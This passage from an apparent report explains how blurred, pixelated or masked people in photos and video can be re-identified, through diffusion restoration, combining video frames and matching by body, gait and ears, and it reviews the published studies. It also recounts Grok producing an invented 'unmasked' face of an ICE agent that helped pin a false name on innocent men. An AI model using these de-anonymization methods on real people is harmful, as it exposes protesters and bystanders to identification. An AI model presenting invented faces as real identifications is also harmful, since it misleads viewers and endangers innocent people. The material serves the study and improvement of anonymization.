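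Diffusion models also partly memorize the pictures they learn from. Zhai and colleagues rely on this tendency, which developers usually regard as a defect. If the collection includes other photographs of the marcher, the model may use her nose or jaw from those to fill in what the blur destroyed. The attack resembles the lookup attacks on pixelated text because a model trained on thousands of blurred faces already has something like the answers stored in it.

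Because the procedure starts from random noise, it produces a different face each time. Under heavy blur the faces vary widely, and only some closely resemble the target. Revelio makes 50 attempts. For each one, an ordinary face recognizer finds the nearest photograph in the gallery and counts a vote for the person pictured. Revelio then picks the person with the most votes. Zhai and colleagues chose voting over averaging the 50 faces because a few very good attempts can identify someone, and averaging would dilute them.

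In the last stage, Revelio trains the model a little further on the gallery photographs of the person who won the vote, then restores the picture again. This modestly reduced the average distance from the true face, from 0.71 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 means the same face and the heavily blurred pictures scored 1.50. Because this stage comes after the vote, it cannot correct a wrong name. If the vote picks the wrong person, the extra training should make the portrait look more like that person, so a strong likeness between the final portrait and the person Revelio named is poor evidence that the name is right.

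### How well the vote worked

Zhai and colleagues tested Revelio on 97 photographs, each 256 × 256 pixels, of 50 people who all had other photographs in the gallery. The light blur used a kernel 37 pixels wide and the heavy blur one 81 pixels wide, which give standard deviations of 5.9 and 12.5 pixels under OpenCV's rule. The researchers compared Revelio with Fantômas, which they retrained for both blurs; a parrot recognizer; two general face restorers, GFP-GAN and DifFace; and PULSE, which enlarges small pictures. The table gives the percentage of photographs matched to the right person.

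| Method | Light blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 100 | 95.9 |
| Recognizer trained on blurred faces | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| Fantômas | 35.0 | 8.0 |
| DifFace | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| GFP-GAN | 26.8 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary recognizer, no restoration | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| PULSE | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The ordinary recognizer failed completely on the heavily blurred faces, so a publisher who tested the blur with it would have judged the blur safe. The recognizer trained on blurred faces correctly identified the person in 50 of the same 97 pictures, and Revelio did so in 93. In the examples of errors that Zhai and colleagues printed, the person Revelio wrongly chose looks very much like the right one.

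Under the light blur, every restorer except Revelio did worse than no restoration. The recognizer identified three fewer photographs after Fantômas, which could be chance, and eleven fewer after GFP-GAN. Zhai and colleagues describe no retraining of GFP-GAN, DifFace or PULSE for this task, and developers build such tools to repair accidental damage such as camera shake. Someone restoring a relative's picture from a bad negative can't tell that the nose has changed slightly, and may not mind, but such small changes affect recognition.

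The test favoured Revelio because the photographs were high-quality celebrity portraits, mostly taken from the front, and every target was in the gallery. Revelio can also report that a face has no match in the gallery, although it sometimes gets this wrong. The attacker did not need to know the exact blur, however. A separate network estimated the kernel width from the blurred picture with an average error of less than one pixel, and restorations stayed good when the width was off by up to six pixels. Restoration also worked on blurs that used a different rule for the standard deviation, provided they looked similar to one that Revelio had trained on. For these variations, Zhai and colleagues reported the quality of the restored faces but not how many people they could still identify.

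The retrained recognizer's 51.5% is lower than the more than 60% that Hanisch and colleagues reached with a wider kernel and smaller pictures. Their recognizer chose among 1,000 people and had more photographs of each, whereas Zhai and colleagues had about five per person on average. Revelio's lead may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of training an ordinary recognizer on so few examples.

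Zhai and colleagues tested no blur stronger than the 81-pixel kernel. They argue that a stronger one would make training harder but not impossible, as long as the blurred picture still depends on the original. That condition is too weak, because a face reduced to a single grey value still depends on the original, yet the value carries at most 8 bits, and choosing among 6,084 people takes 12.6. Some strength of blur must therefore be safe against a gallery of a given size. Their experiments show that this strength is well above the one at which people, and recognizers trained on clear faces, can no longer identify anyone.

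### Compression as a defence

Zhai and colleagues then tested whether further processing of the lightly blurred pictures would break the attack. Saving the pictures as JPEG files at the default setting of a common image library cut Revelio's success from 100% to 0%. Adding random noise also cut it to 0%, as did replacing Gaussian blur with box blur, which gives every pixel in the window the same weight. Turning the pictures upside down reduced success only to 87.6%.

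The restoration model had trained only on uncompressed pictures, so this test had the same flaw as naive recognition. When Zhai and colleagues trained the model further on pictures with both blur and compression, it identified 86 of the 97 faces (88.66%). Most photographs on the web are JPEGs, so this result suggests that people whose faces appear blurred on news sites may still be identifiable.

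Zhai and colleagues did not retrain Revelio for noise or box blur, so its zeros for those methods show only that an attacker who expects a different method will fail. They also tested compression only with the light blur, so it is unknown how well Revelio would do on a heavily blurred JPEG, which is closer to what a careful newspaper might publish. A publisher could make retraining harder by choosing the processing at random for each picture and keeping the choice secret. Zhai and colleagues mention this idea but prefer to defeat retraining altogether by covering the whole face with a black or white square.

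### A sharp face of the wrong person

PULSE did not identify anyone in the table, although its restored faces look sharp. The program, which Menon and colleagues published in 2020, searches the possible outputs of a face generator for one that matches the degraded picture when shrunk to the same size. Averaging discards so much detail that a huge number of faces would match, so there is no reason why the one PULSE finds should be the right one.

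In measurements by Zhai and colleagues, PULSE made lightly blurred faces look more like real photographs but slightly less like the people in them. One score compares a set of pictures with real photographs, and lower is better. It improved from 148 for the blurred pictures to 105 for PULSE's portraits, while the average distance from the true person's face rose from 1.32 to 1.37. PULSE's developers made it to enlarge pictures, not to identify people, so its score of zero reflects a use for which they did not design it. The risk is that someone who sees the portrait will not know this.

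On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos. Within hours, people on X were asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to "unmask" him, and the resulting face spread across social media, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (Goldin, 2026), an Associated Press fact check, found other fabricated pictures circulating.

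A blurred jaw leaves smeared traces in the picture that a model can use, but a jaw behind cloth leaves almost nothing except a rough outline, so everything Grok drew there was invented. The altered pictures in Tuquero (2026), *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, a fact check for PolitiFact, differ even in what the man was doing. One shows him pointing, and others show him smiling or holding his phone in both hands. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so the result can be clear and still be worthless for identifying anyone. Gizmodo compared its usefulness with that of a random photo from the internet.

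The false picture circulated with a false name. NPR reported that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. One of them told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. Tuquero notes that this man resembles the one in the generated pictures, but neither NPR nor Tuquero could establish where the name came from. The picture gave people a reason to trust the wrong identification, whether someone matched the invented face to his or the name started as a rumour that the resemblance made easier to believe.

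The human rights researchers anlen and Ivens (2026) draw a more alarming lesson in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* They argue that AI turned the Minneapolis picture into a face that could be checked against databases, and that the line between identifiable and non-identifying images had collapsed. This goes too far for a masked face. Someone could run the generated portrait through a face search, but wherever the search relied on the invented half of the face, any match would be an innocent person who happened to resemble it.

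A better reason for worry comes from anlen and Ivens's own experiment, in which they put a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial refocusing tools. The tools produced plausible faces that suggested an age, a gender and an ethnicity, though anlen and Ivens do not claim that these were the children's real faces. The tools can't have added new information about the children, because they work only from the blurred picture and general patterns learned from faces, but they made what was already in the picture easier to see. A viewer who would have ignored the blurred faces now sees two particular children, and may start comparing them with children in the neighbourhood.

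Several news organizations soon named the ICE agent without needing to see his face, although the Department of Homeland Security refused to name him. The homeland security secretary and the vice president had both said publicly that a car had dragged the same agent in June. Tuquero found that the vice president's details matched a federal court filing that named the agent. Identifying someone by matching details like these to a source that contains names is called linkage, and a mask does not protect against it.

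## Combining the frames of a video

Mahloujifar and colleagues found that nobody can undo coarse pixelation in a single photograph. But if the news site films the marcher for ten seconds, its software pixelates her face about 250 times, once per frame. Whenever she moves slightly against the grid, each block averages a different part of her face, so one frame may keep detail that another loses.

### Two frames of a small picture

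Suppose blocks two pixels wide hide a row of four pixels with the values 10, 50, 90 and 20. The video frame shows only the averages, 30 and 55. An attacker can't recover the row from this frame alone, because 6,771 different rows of whole numbers give the same two averages.

Before the next frame, the subject moves one pixel to the left while the grid stays where it is. The first pixel slides out from under the mosaic, so the frame shows its true value, 10. The block beside it now covers the 50 and the 90 and shows 70. The remaining pixels follow by subtraction:

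2 × 30 − 10 = 50

2 × 70 − 50 = 90

2 × 55 − 90 = 20

The attacker has recovered the real values, not invented them. But without the exposed pixel, 31 rows would still fit all three averages, because adding the same amount to the 10 and the 90 and subtracting it from the 50 and the 20 leaves every average unchanged.

Rounding makes the subtraction less reliable. If the row is 10, 51, 92 and 17, the true averages are 30.5, 71.5 and 54.5. Software that rounds halves to the nearest even number stores 30, 72 and 54, and the same subtraction gives 50, 94 and 14. The errors are 1, 2 and 3 grey levels, and in a longer row they could keep growing. Rounding also causes larger errors with larger blocks. It can move an average by half a level, so the sum of the 100 pixels in a 10 × 10 block is uncertain by up to 50 levels either way.

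Attackers therefore also assume that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Of the 31 rows that fit the first example when no pixel is exposed, the smoothest is 0, 60, 80, 30. Every value is wrong by 10, but the pattern of dark, medium, bright and dark is right, which may be enough to read a letter.

### Whole pictures

In 2011, Cavedon, Foschini and Vigna, in *Getting the Face Behind the Squares*, wrote the problem for a whole video as a system of linear equations,

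*P x* = *b*,

where *x* lists the hidden pixels and *b* lists the block colours from every frame, along with any pixels that emerged from under the mosaic. Each row of *P* describes one block in one frame. For blocks *g* pixels wide, it contains 1/*g*² for each of the *g*² pixels under the block and 0 for all the others.

A full solution needs the grid to fall on the picture in all *g*² possible positions, which is 16 for 4 × 4 blocks and 64 for 8 × 8 blocks. With 10 × 10 blocks over a 60 × 60 pixel area, each frame supplies 36 averages, so it takes 100 differently placed frames to get one equation for each of the 3,600 pixels.

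Solving these equations directly failed even on an artificial video with all the positions it needed. The result was a chessboard pattern, with many values outside the range a pixel can have. Cavedon and colleagues instead searched for the picture that makes

‖*P x* − *b* − *ε*‖² + *α* · TV(*x*)

as small as possible. Here *ε* allows each block colour a rounding error of up to half a grey level. TV(*x*), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and *α* sets how much smoothness counts. This penalty removes speckle but tolerates sharp edges, such as the outline of a letter.

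On the artificial video, the method still worked when the researchers discarded a random half of the 100 frames. Its error grew in proportion to the width of the blocks. They then tested it on two real recordings from a consumer camcorder. For the first, someone stood behind a car and tried to hold the camera still for four seconds. Small hand tremors moved the number plate under a grid of 4 × 4 blocks, and the researchers measured this movement from the rest of the car, which was in plain view. The recovered plate was clearly readable.

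The other recording showed a face for ten seconds under 8 × 8 blocks. About 50 of the 300 frames fitted the solution badly, some because the person had blinked, and removing them kept detail around the eyes. Cavedon and colleagues describe the recovered face as clearly identifiable, but this is only their own judgement of one face. They acknowledge that, without further development, the method works only if the subject stays still relative to the background and the camera does little more than shift or tilt slightly. The method assumes that every frame shows the same picture, which is not true when a marcher turns her head.

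### Two later demonstrations

Positive Security's *Recovering redacted information from pixelated videos* (2022), a blog post, describes a simpler method that solves no equations. Its author filmed a letter with a phone, pixelated the bank account number, shifted the frames to keep the letter still, and averaged them. In the four-pixel example, the pixel with value 50 is covered by a block of 30 in one frame and a block of 70 in the other, which average to 50. The pixel with value 90 comes out as only 62.5. Averaging the frames therefore removes the edges of the blocks but leaves the picture blurry.

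That was enough to read the account number, except for one digit that could have been a 1 or a 7. This doubt may not protect anyone, because many account and card numbers contain check digits that expose a wrong guess. The author also tried the method on a pixelated number plate in a television documentary and got a partial reading, but had no original to compare it with. Three general programs for sharpening video left the account number illegible. Censored video is in one respect easier to attack than ordinary poor footage, because everything around the mosaic is sharp and the attacker can measure the movement precisely.

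The public challenge that three people solved within a day in 2025 also depended on movement. Geerling had moved a window around the screen while a mosaic hid its contents, and compares the effect to a picture sliding past behind shutters. One solver first selected the window by hand and got a blotchy image. Better tracking and more frames made the text perfectly legible. AI tools that help write the code have probably lowered the skill required. Geerling thinks the task would once have taken a supercomputer and a PhD, but the supercomputer is an exaggeration, since Cavedon and colleagues called their own procedure inexpensive.

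Geerling also suspects that blur might hold up better than pixelation. Movement does add less information to a blurred video, because shifting a picture only shifts its Gaussian blur. But a blurred frame usually keeps more detail than a pixelated one, and averaging many frames can reduce the camera noise and rounding errors that make blur hard to undo.

### Faces that move

Faces turn, talk and blink, so shifting whole frames can't line them up. Shuvi, Fish and colleagues (2020) used two neural networks in *Neural Alignment for Face De-pixelization*. One learns to bend a pixelated frame to match another frame from the same video. The other receives five aligned frames, the one to restore and two from each side of it, and produces a clear picture. They used 977 YouTube clips of people talking to the camera, reserving a tenth for testing. In the main experiment, each face was pixelated to 16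 × 16 blocks.

The restored faces scored 0.887 for similarity to the real person, where 1 is a perfect match. A method that restored each frame separately scored 0.705. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Shuvi and colleagues used the same face recognition network to train their system and to compute the score. Testing their system with different numbers of frames gives better evidence. Similarity rose greatly from one frame to five. It rose more slowly from five to 15, and the pictures became blurrier.

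They did not test whether a recognizer could pick the right person out of a gallery. When they reduced the face to 8 × 8 blocks, the system still drew plausible faces, but they looked less like the real people. It also had trouble with unusual head positions and fine details such as wrinkles. Using more frames reduces the invented detail but does not eliminate it.

Newer restorers have the same weakness. In *RGFVR*, Eteke, Tosun and Steinbach (2026) compared methods on face videos that they had blurred, shrunk, compressed and made noisy. Four video restorers that used only the damaged footage scored between 0.55 and 0.59 for similarity to the real person, measured with a different recognizer from the one Shuvi and colleagues used. One of them failed to preserve a person's blue eye color. The researchers' own method, which also uses a clear photograph of the person, scored 0.71.

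This would help someone repair a video of a known person, but an attacker who supplies the photograph has already guessed who is in the video. Like Revelio's final portrait, the restored face will probably look more like the guessed person, even if the guess is wrong. Eteke and colleagues did not test pixelated video.

### Combining readings instead of pixels

Attackers can also read each frame separately and take a majority vote, which requires no alignment. Suppose software reads each character of a seven-character number plate correctly 70% of the time. It reads the whole plate correctly in 8% of single frames (0.7⁷). With a vote on each character across five frames whose errors are independent, at least three of the five readings are correct 84% of the time, and the whole plate is correct about 29% of the time.

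Errors in real video are not independent, because neighbouring frames share the same glare and distance, so the gain is smaller. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025) reports that software read 1.7% of plates from poor images, 31.1% after a neural network had sharpened them, and 44.7% when the readings of five sharpened images were combined by vote.

The top five teams in the *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* all combined the five frames in some way, though they disagreed about whether to sharpen the images. The winners added up the scores for each possible character across frames before choosing one. The third-placed team ran four recognizers on each of the five frames and took a vote among the 20 readings.

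Leaving a character blank can also be useful. Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan (2026), in *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble*, entered a contest that supplied ten frames of each French plate, with some plates only 12 pixels wide. Their system leaves a character blank when its confidence is below one third. It scored 9.73 out of 10, although they had chosen some settings using the same test images. An incomplete plate can still help identify a car, especially if the video shows its make and colour.

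None of these plates was deliberately pixelated, but each pixel of a distant camera also averages the light from a small part of the scene, so reading these plates is closely related to reading pixelated ones.

### Several cameras

Many cameras film a march. In *SoK* (2026), Amar, Moured and colleagues surveyed methods for anonymizing video and found that only a handful of the 41 publications they selected dealt with several cameras filming the same scene. They consider an attacker who has all the anonymized recordings and combines them into a single embedding. One camera may show a marcher's jaw in profile and another the distance between her eyes, and a recognizer can use both even though the two cameras' frames don't line up as flat images.

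The survey describes this risk but does not measure it, partly because researchers lack suitable collections of test videos. Positive Security recounts a case in which a French television programme blurred a QR code that gave access to some cryptocurrency. Two researchers reconstructed the code in 16 hours from small fragments visible in different camera shots, using their knowledge of how QR codes store data. A face has no such coding rules to check the result against, so combining views of a face gives a less certain answer.

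Different editors may also protect the same person differently. If one news site covers a marcher's face with a black box and another publishes the same moment from a different angle with light pixelation, an attacker can see whatever the pixelation leaves visible.

### Frames that the mask missed

A single unprotected frame can make reconstruction unnecessary. Software that hides faces in video has to find them first, and it may lose someone who turns away, passes behind a banner or moves too fast. If it missed one frame in a thousand at random, a ten-second clip with 250 frames would have a 22% chance of showing the face at least once. In practice, misses cluster, so fewer clips show the face, but those that do may show it for longer.

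In *OpenVeil*, Yang and Hostens (2026) measured such lapses while hiding farm workers and visitors in 651 hours of video from calf barns. In early footage, up to 3.4 seconds (85 frames) passed between consecutive detections of a person. They therefore made each mosaic 20% larger on every side and kept it in place for two seconds before and after each detection. On a deliberately difficult set of 145 people, the mosaic hid at least 90% of the box around the person in 120 cases without these margins and 140 with them.

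Positive Security found similar lapses in professional documentaries, including a web address that showed for a few frames when the blur lost track of it. Blurring also commonly fails in the frame just before or after a cut. Replacing the video afterwards can make things worse, because anyone who saved the earlier version can compare the two and find what the publisher wanted to hide.

### When extra frames add nothing

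If neither the subject nor the camera moves, every frame gives the same block averages apart from camera noise, so more frames reduce that noise but add no new equations. A movement of exactly one block width doesn't help much either, because the same pixels stay grouped together.

A grid that follows the subject perfectly has the same effect, but perfect tracking is rare. A face grows under the grid as it comes closer to the camera, and a tracking error of a fraction of a pixel changes which pixels each block averages. Positive Security expects the method to work on a moving grid unless the grid stays aligned with the subject throughout.

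Yang and Hostens fix their grid to the image so that the mosaic does not flicker. People therefore move relative to the grid, as an attacker needs them to. But the smallest blocks are 20 pixels wide, so a full set of positions would take 400 frames, or at least 16 seconds at 25 frames per second, and a person at work rarely keeps the same pose for that long. Yang and Hostens tested whether the mosaic covered people, but not whether someone could reconstruct what was under it.

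A fully opaque mask prevents reconstruction of a moving face as long as it covers the face in every frame. A black box that trails slightly behind the face exposes a strip of cheek in one frame and an ear in another, and an attacker can combine the pieces. Even a box that never slips leaves the person's body and gait visible.

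## Identification by body, gait and ears

Residual identifiers are cues that remain when a publisher has fully hidden a face, such as a marcher's coat, build, walk and sometimes an ear. They differ most in how long they last, which limits how much time can pass between two pictures if software is to match them.

| Residual identifier | What the software compares | How long it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
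| Clothing | Colours, patterns, shoes, bags | Hours, until the person changes |
| Body shape | Proportions of shoulders, trunk and limbs | Months or more |
| Gait | How the body's outline changes over a stride | Months or more |
| Ears | Ridges and folds of the outer ear | Years |

### How a network learns a body

Software that matches bodies computes an embedding, as a face recognizer does, but from a picture of the whole person. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, trained four such networks on 1.9 million pictures of 4,788 people. The training compares three pictures at a time: a picture *a* of someone, another picture *p* of the same person, and a picture *n* of somebody else. In its usual form, it makes

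max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*)

as small as possible, where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a fixed margin. The result is zero once the stranger's picture lies further from *a* than the person's own picture does, by at least *m*. Metz and colleagues picked the strangers whose embeddings lay closest to *a*, so that the network had to learn fine differences.

The network learns whatever separates people in its training pictures, because this formula does not distinguish clothes from bodies. If each person wears the same outfit in every picture, clothing is the easiest thing to learn. The network has to rely on build and hair only if people sometimes change clothes.

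Networks that have learned to rely on clothes are less accurate when people dress alike. In *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire*, Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues (2024) collected pictures of 1,847 people in Iran and Iraq, including women in hijabs and mourners dressed in black. They measured a leading network's mean average precision, which is high when all the pictures of the right person rank near the top. The score was about half what the network got on a standard set of pictures from a Beijing campus. Similar clothing can't explain the whole drop, because the new footage also has awkward camera angles and lighting, and accuracy rose considerably after training on it. Still, marchers who all wear black probably make this kind of matching harder.

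### Hidden heads in photo albums

*Faceless Person Recognition: Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh et al., 2016) tested whether software could name people in photo albums after their entire heads had been covered in the images. The test used about 13,000 appearances of roughly 600 people on the photo-sharing site Flickr. About half of each person's appearances, ten on average, were tagged with their identity, and the system had to name the person in the rest.

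Neural networks extracted features of the head, body and surroundings in each photo, and a classifier scored how well each name fitted. Another network estimated which people in an album were the same person. The system then chose names that fitted the individual photos and were consistent across photos that seemed to show the same person. It could therefore use a clear view of someone in one photo to identify them in another where their head was hidden.

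With every head visible, the system named 86.4% of people correctly when the tagged photos came from the same events, and 51.1% when they came from other days. With black boxes over all the heads in both the tagged and untagged photos, it named 71.3% correctly in the same-event test and 23.9% in the other-day test. The best blind guess would have been right about 0.8% of the time in the same-event test and 2% in the other-day test.

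The system's performance fell more when photos were taken on different days than when every head was hidden, probably because people had changed clothes, though the lighting and surroundings also differed. Oh and colleagues conclude that having no tagged photos from the same event protects a person better than having a black box over their head in every photo from it.

Hiding a head in only one picture protected people much less. In a preliminary test with tags from other days, the system could name 15% of people from the photo with the hidden head alone, and 39% when it could also use other photos that showed their heads. So the news site's box over the marcher's face protects her less if a bystander has posted clear pictures of her from the same afternoon.

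These networks used a design from 2012, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test was closed-world, meaning that everyone the system had to name also appeared in tagged photos. The system could also see the scenery, so some of its success may have come from recognizing the place rather than the person.

### One number, two readings

Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020), in *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, tested whether blurring the faces in datasets for person matching would make them unusable for research. They used software to find and blur each face in five public collections of pedestrians filmed by several cameras, using a blur radius of one eighth of the face's width. Then they measured how often six networks could find the same person in another picture. Average rank-1 accuracy fell from 66.69% to 65.45%. Retraining the networks on blurred pictures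 raised it to 66.25%.

They concluded that researchers can safely anonymize such datasets by blurring faces, and could perhaps release collections that privacy concerns had kept back. The blurred pictures are almost as useful as the originals for developing matching software. But that software is built to recognize people, so its accuracy also measures how well a matching attack works. After blurring, the attack succeeded 98% as often as before. If blurring had made the pedestrians unrecognizable, accuracy would have collapsed and the datasets would have been useless for this research.

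Redacting the face more heavily hardly changes this. On one of the five collections, the best network scored 95.5% on the original pictures, 95.0% with faces blurred and 94.6% with every face pixel blacked out, so it relied very little on the face even in the original pictures.

Dietlmeier and colleagues' reading has some support. The pictures have no names attached, and the collections that do have names consist mostly of faces, so blurring faces removes the most direct way to find a person's name. It doesn't do so completely, because the face detector missed about a tenth of the faces in three of the five datasets.

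The drop may also have been small because, as Metz and colleagues note, people in almost all of these datasets wear the same clothes throughout, which could have made up for the missing face. They therefore put black boxes over faces in two datasets where people change clothes. All four of their networks became less accurate on most measures, but the two stronger ones lost less accuracy. Hiding the face thus protects people better against matching across days than within one day, and better networks reduce that protection.

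### Blurring, masking or replacing the whole body

Publishers can also hide people's bodies, which can identify them. *Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so on 50 third-person video clips, treating each clip as one identity. An attacker took pictures of a person from the first 40% of an original clip and searched for the best match among pictures from the last 40% of all the protected clips. A match counted as correct if it came from the same clip. Because the pictures came from different moments, the attacker couldn't simply match an identical pose against an identical background. With 50 clips, a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

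The attacks used four kinds of off-the-shelf network. One matched general appearance, one was trained to ignore clothes, one recognized faces and one recognized gait. The protections included DeepPrivacy2, an older program that generates a synthetic face or body separately for each frame, and the researchers' own program, MOSAIC, which does not use pixelation despite its name. The table gives the percentage of matches that were correct.

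| Protection | Appearance | Ignoring clothes | Face | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 96.2 | 98.4 | 83.0 |
| Synthetic face only (DeepPrivacy2) | 97.5 | 95.2 | 22.4 | 76.6 |
| Blur over the whole body | 78.7 | 85.1 | 68.2 | 61.7 |
| Grey fill over the whole body | 6.1 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 21.3 |
| Synthetic body (DeepPrivacy2) | 33.1 | 30.1 | 4.9 | 74.5 |
| Synthetic body (MOSAIC) | 24.5 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 42.6 |

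Replacing only the face was effective against the face recognizer but not against the appearance network, whose accuracy rose from 95.0% to 97.5%. That rise is within the margin of error for 50 clips, so it doesn't mean that a synthetic face makes people easier to match. Blurring the whole body with a kernel 99 pixels wide also left most people recognizable. The face recognizer, which had no special training for blur, was still right 68.2% of the time.

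The 6.1% result, which makes masking people out with grey look like the most protective method, overstates its protection. The grey fill interfered with the software that finds people, which detected someone in the relevant frames of only eight clips, and Chen and colleagues counted every undetected person as a failed match. The grey patch follows the outline of the body with a small margin, so a viewer can still see a person-shaped patch move across the scene. An attacker who expected this could use the patch as a silhouette. Chen and colleagues' gait network wasn't designed to look for grey patches, but it was still right 21.3% of the time. A plain rectangle covering the whole person would hide the outline better.

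MOSAIC finds each person in a clip, greys them out and uses a video generator to fill the gap with someone of a different age, build, skin tone and outfit. The generator receives the shape of the gap in every frame but not the original person's appearance. The shape shows where the arms and legs should go, so the new video preserves what the person is doing and much of how they walk. Gait matching fell from 83.0% to 42.6%, which is still about 20 times chance.

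The test also favoured the defences, because the attackers had not trained on MOSAIC's output. Chen and colleagues name adaptive attackers as a next step. Zhai and colleagues identified far more blurred faces with a recognizer trained on blurred images, so someone who ran MOSAIC on videos of strangers and trained a recognizer on the results would probably beat 24.5%, though the study can't show by how much.

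Chen and colleagues' results were much weaker on 49 first-person clips filmed through eye-tracking glasses in Vienna's Belvedere Museum. The appearance network matched only 29.4% of the unprotected clips, which left little room for any protection to lower the rate. MOSAIC lowered it to 12.2%. Gait matching fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, a difference of about two clips.

In the museum data, the face recognizer was still right 16.3% of the time after grey fill, which should have removed every living visitor's face. Some of the matching faces were most likely in paintings. The software deliberately leaves painted people unchanged, and in a variant of MOSAIC that replaced them as well, face matching fell from 17.0% to 7.8%.

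### Recognizing a walk

Gait recognition usually starts by reducing the walker in each frame to a black-and-white silhouette. *SilLang* (2026) reduces each silhouette to 64 by 44 pixels, each marked as body or background. A network turns a sequence of silhouettes into one embedding that reflects body shape and movement. Because silhouettes have no colours or facial features, a change of shirt matters less than it does to an appearance network, though a bulky coat alters the outline. *MMGait* (2026) found that silhouettes and full-colour pictures worked best among the inputs that software can derive from ordinary video.

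Gait recognition is more accurate in small, controlled tests than on footage from real streets and buildings. *MHRGait* (2026) compares methods on CASIA-B, a standard collection of 124 people. The best silhouette method in the comparison identified people correctly 99.3% of the time when they walked normally, 97.4% when they carried a bag and 90.3% when they wore different clothing. *DPAGait* (2026) describes two of the main collections of real-world footage: Gait3D, with 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras, and GREW, with 26,000 people. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports rank-1 accuracy of 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW.

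Changes of clothing remain the main weakness of gait recognition. On an outdoor collection of about 1,000 people, *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 64.8% accuracy when people had changed clothes. *MHRGait* adds an estimate of how the joints move, which doesn't depend on the outline of the clothing. This improved a standard silhouette network by 18.4 percentage points when people had changed clothes and by 28.4 points at night.

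Software can identify people from silhouettes of them walking. In *GaitProtector*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three recognizers on silhouettes of 15 people from the CASIA-B dataset, and on average the recognizers picked the right person 87.2% of the time. The researchers warn that people who share data often treat silhouettes as a sanitized substitute for video. A hospital might share silhouettes of patients because software can screen for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, from the way someone walks.

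The program GaitProtector redraws the silhouettes of a person walking so that a recognizer rates the walk as less similar to that person's own and more similar to another chosen person's. This reduced average recognition accuracy to 20.0%. It also made the silhouettes less useful medically, since a scoliosis classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 74.2% on a separate collection of patients.

The redrawn walks also matched the chosen other person 47.5% of the time, so protecting one patient could cause somebody else to be wrongly identified. Duan and colleagues recommend modelling the redrawn walks on synthetic ones or on those of people who have consented. In the test they call adaptive, the attacker only converts stray grey pixels to black or white, which raised accuracy from 17.8% to 20.0%. An attacker who trained on redrawn walks could be far more accurate.

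Someone who has been replaced in a video can still be recognized by gait if the replacement moves in the same way. In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) generate a new person in the original's pose, frame by frame. They tested two versions of a gait recognizer on videos of pedestrians, giving the attacker the original videos to search. The versions were right 24.7% and 22.4% of the time before replacement, and 13.0% and 12.8% after it. Accuracy was probably low even before replacement because the recognizer had never trained on this collection.

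Bharadwaj and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who trains on pairs of original and replaced videos. They regard gait as a remaining leak in any method that preserves pose. Researchers who study movement usually want the pose preserved, so removing this leak would make the video less useful to them.

### Ears

A box that covers only the front of the face often leaves an ear visible, especially when the person turns their head. Peddi, Bathini and colleagues describe the ear's structure in *ProtoN* (2025) as stable from age eight to seventy and little affected by facial expression. They credit Alphonse Bertillon, who developed methods for identifying criminals in the nineteenth century, as one of the first to see the ear's value to the police.

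Peddi and colleagues' network combines several pictures of the same ear into one embedding, so that a shadow or a strand of hair in one picture matters less. It reached a rank-1 accuracy of 99.60% on UERC-2023, a collection of ear pictures of 1,310 people, mostly from the web. The test used only 15% of these people, so the network had to match each ear to one of roughly 200 people. It also used at least five pictures of each unknown ear, and a version that used single pictures was clearly less accurate. An attacker might get five usable pictures from a video but seldom from a single news photograph.

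Accuracy was lower on some other collections. Without further training, it was 70% on ears photographed indoors at an Indian university, and 55% on both high-quality laboratory pictures and a set of web pictures made for studying family resemblance. Further training on each collection raised these scores to between 85% and 97%. An attacker therefore needs examples of ears photographed in similar conditions, though they can come from people other than the target.

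Ear recognition needs much sharper pictures than gait recognition does. Peddi and colleagues' network receives each ear at 128 by 128 pixels. An adult's ear is about 6 centimetres tall, so if it fills 128 pixels, the whole person would be about 3,600 pixels tall, which is taller than a 4K video frame. Smaller ears may still work, because the software enlarges them to the same size, but enlarging them doesn't restore the missing detail. Peddi and colleagues don't report how accuracy falls as the original picture shrinks. In a typical surveillance crop, where the person is 128 pixels tall, an ear would be four or five pixels tall, which is almost certainly too small.

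Recognition can also depend on which ear a picture shows. *How Does Bilateral Ear Symmetry Affect Deep Ear Features?* (2025) reviews earlier tests, including one in which the best method recognized only 30% of ears in a difficult web collection. It also reports that accuracy dropped by 35% in an experiment where software had to match left ears to mirrored right ones. Another study found the two sides perfectly symmetric. If the larger drop is typical, a named portrait taken from the left is much less useful for identifying someone whose right ear shows in the published picture.

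### From a matched clip to a name

Most of these tests match two pictures of the same person without finding the person's name. In Chen and colleagues' test, for example, the attackers have the beginning of a clip and find its end. To name the person, an attacker also needs a picture of that person with a name attached, or one that shows enough for software to find the name.

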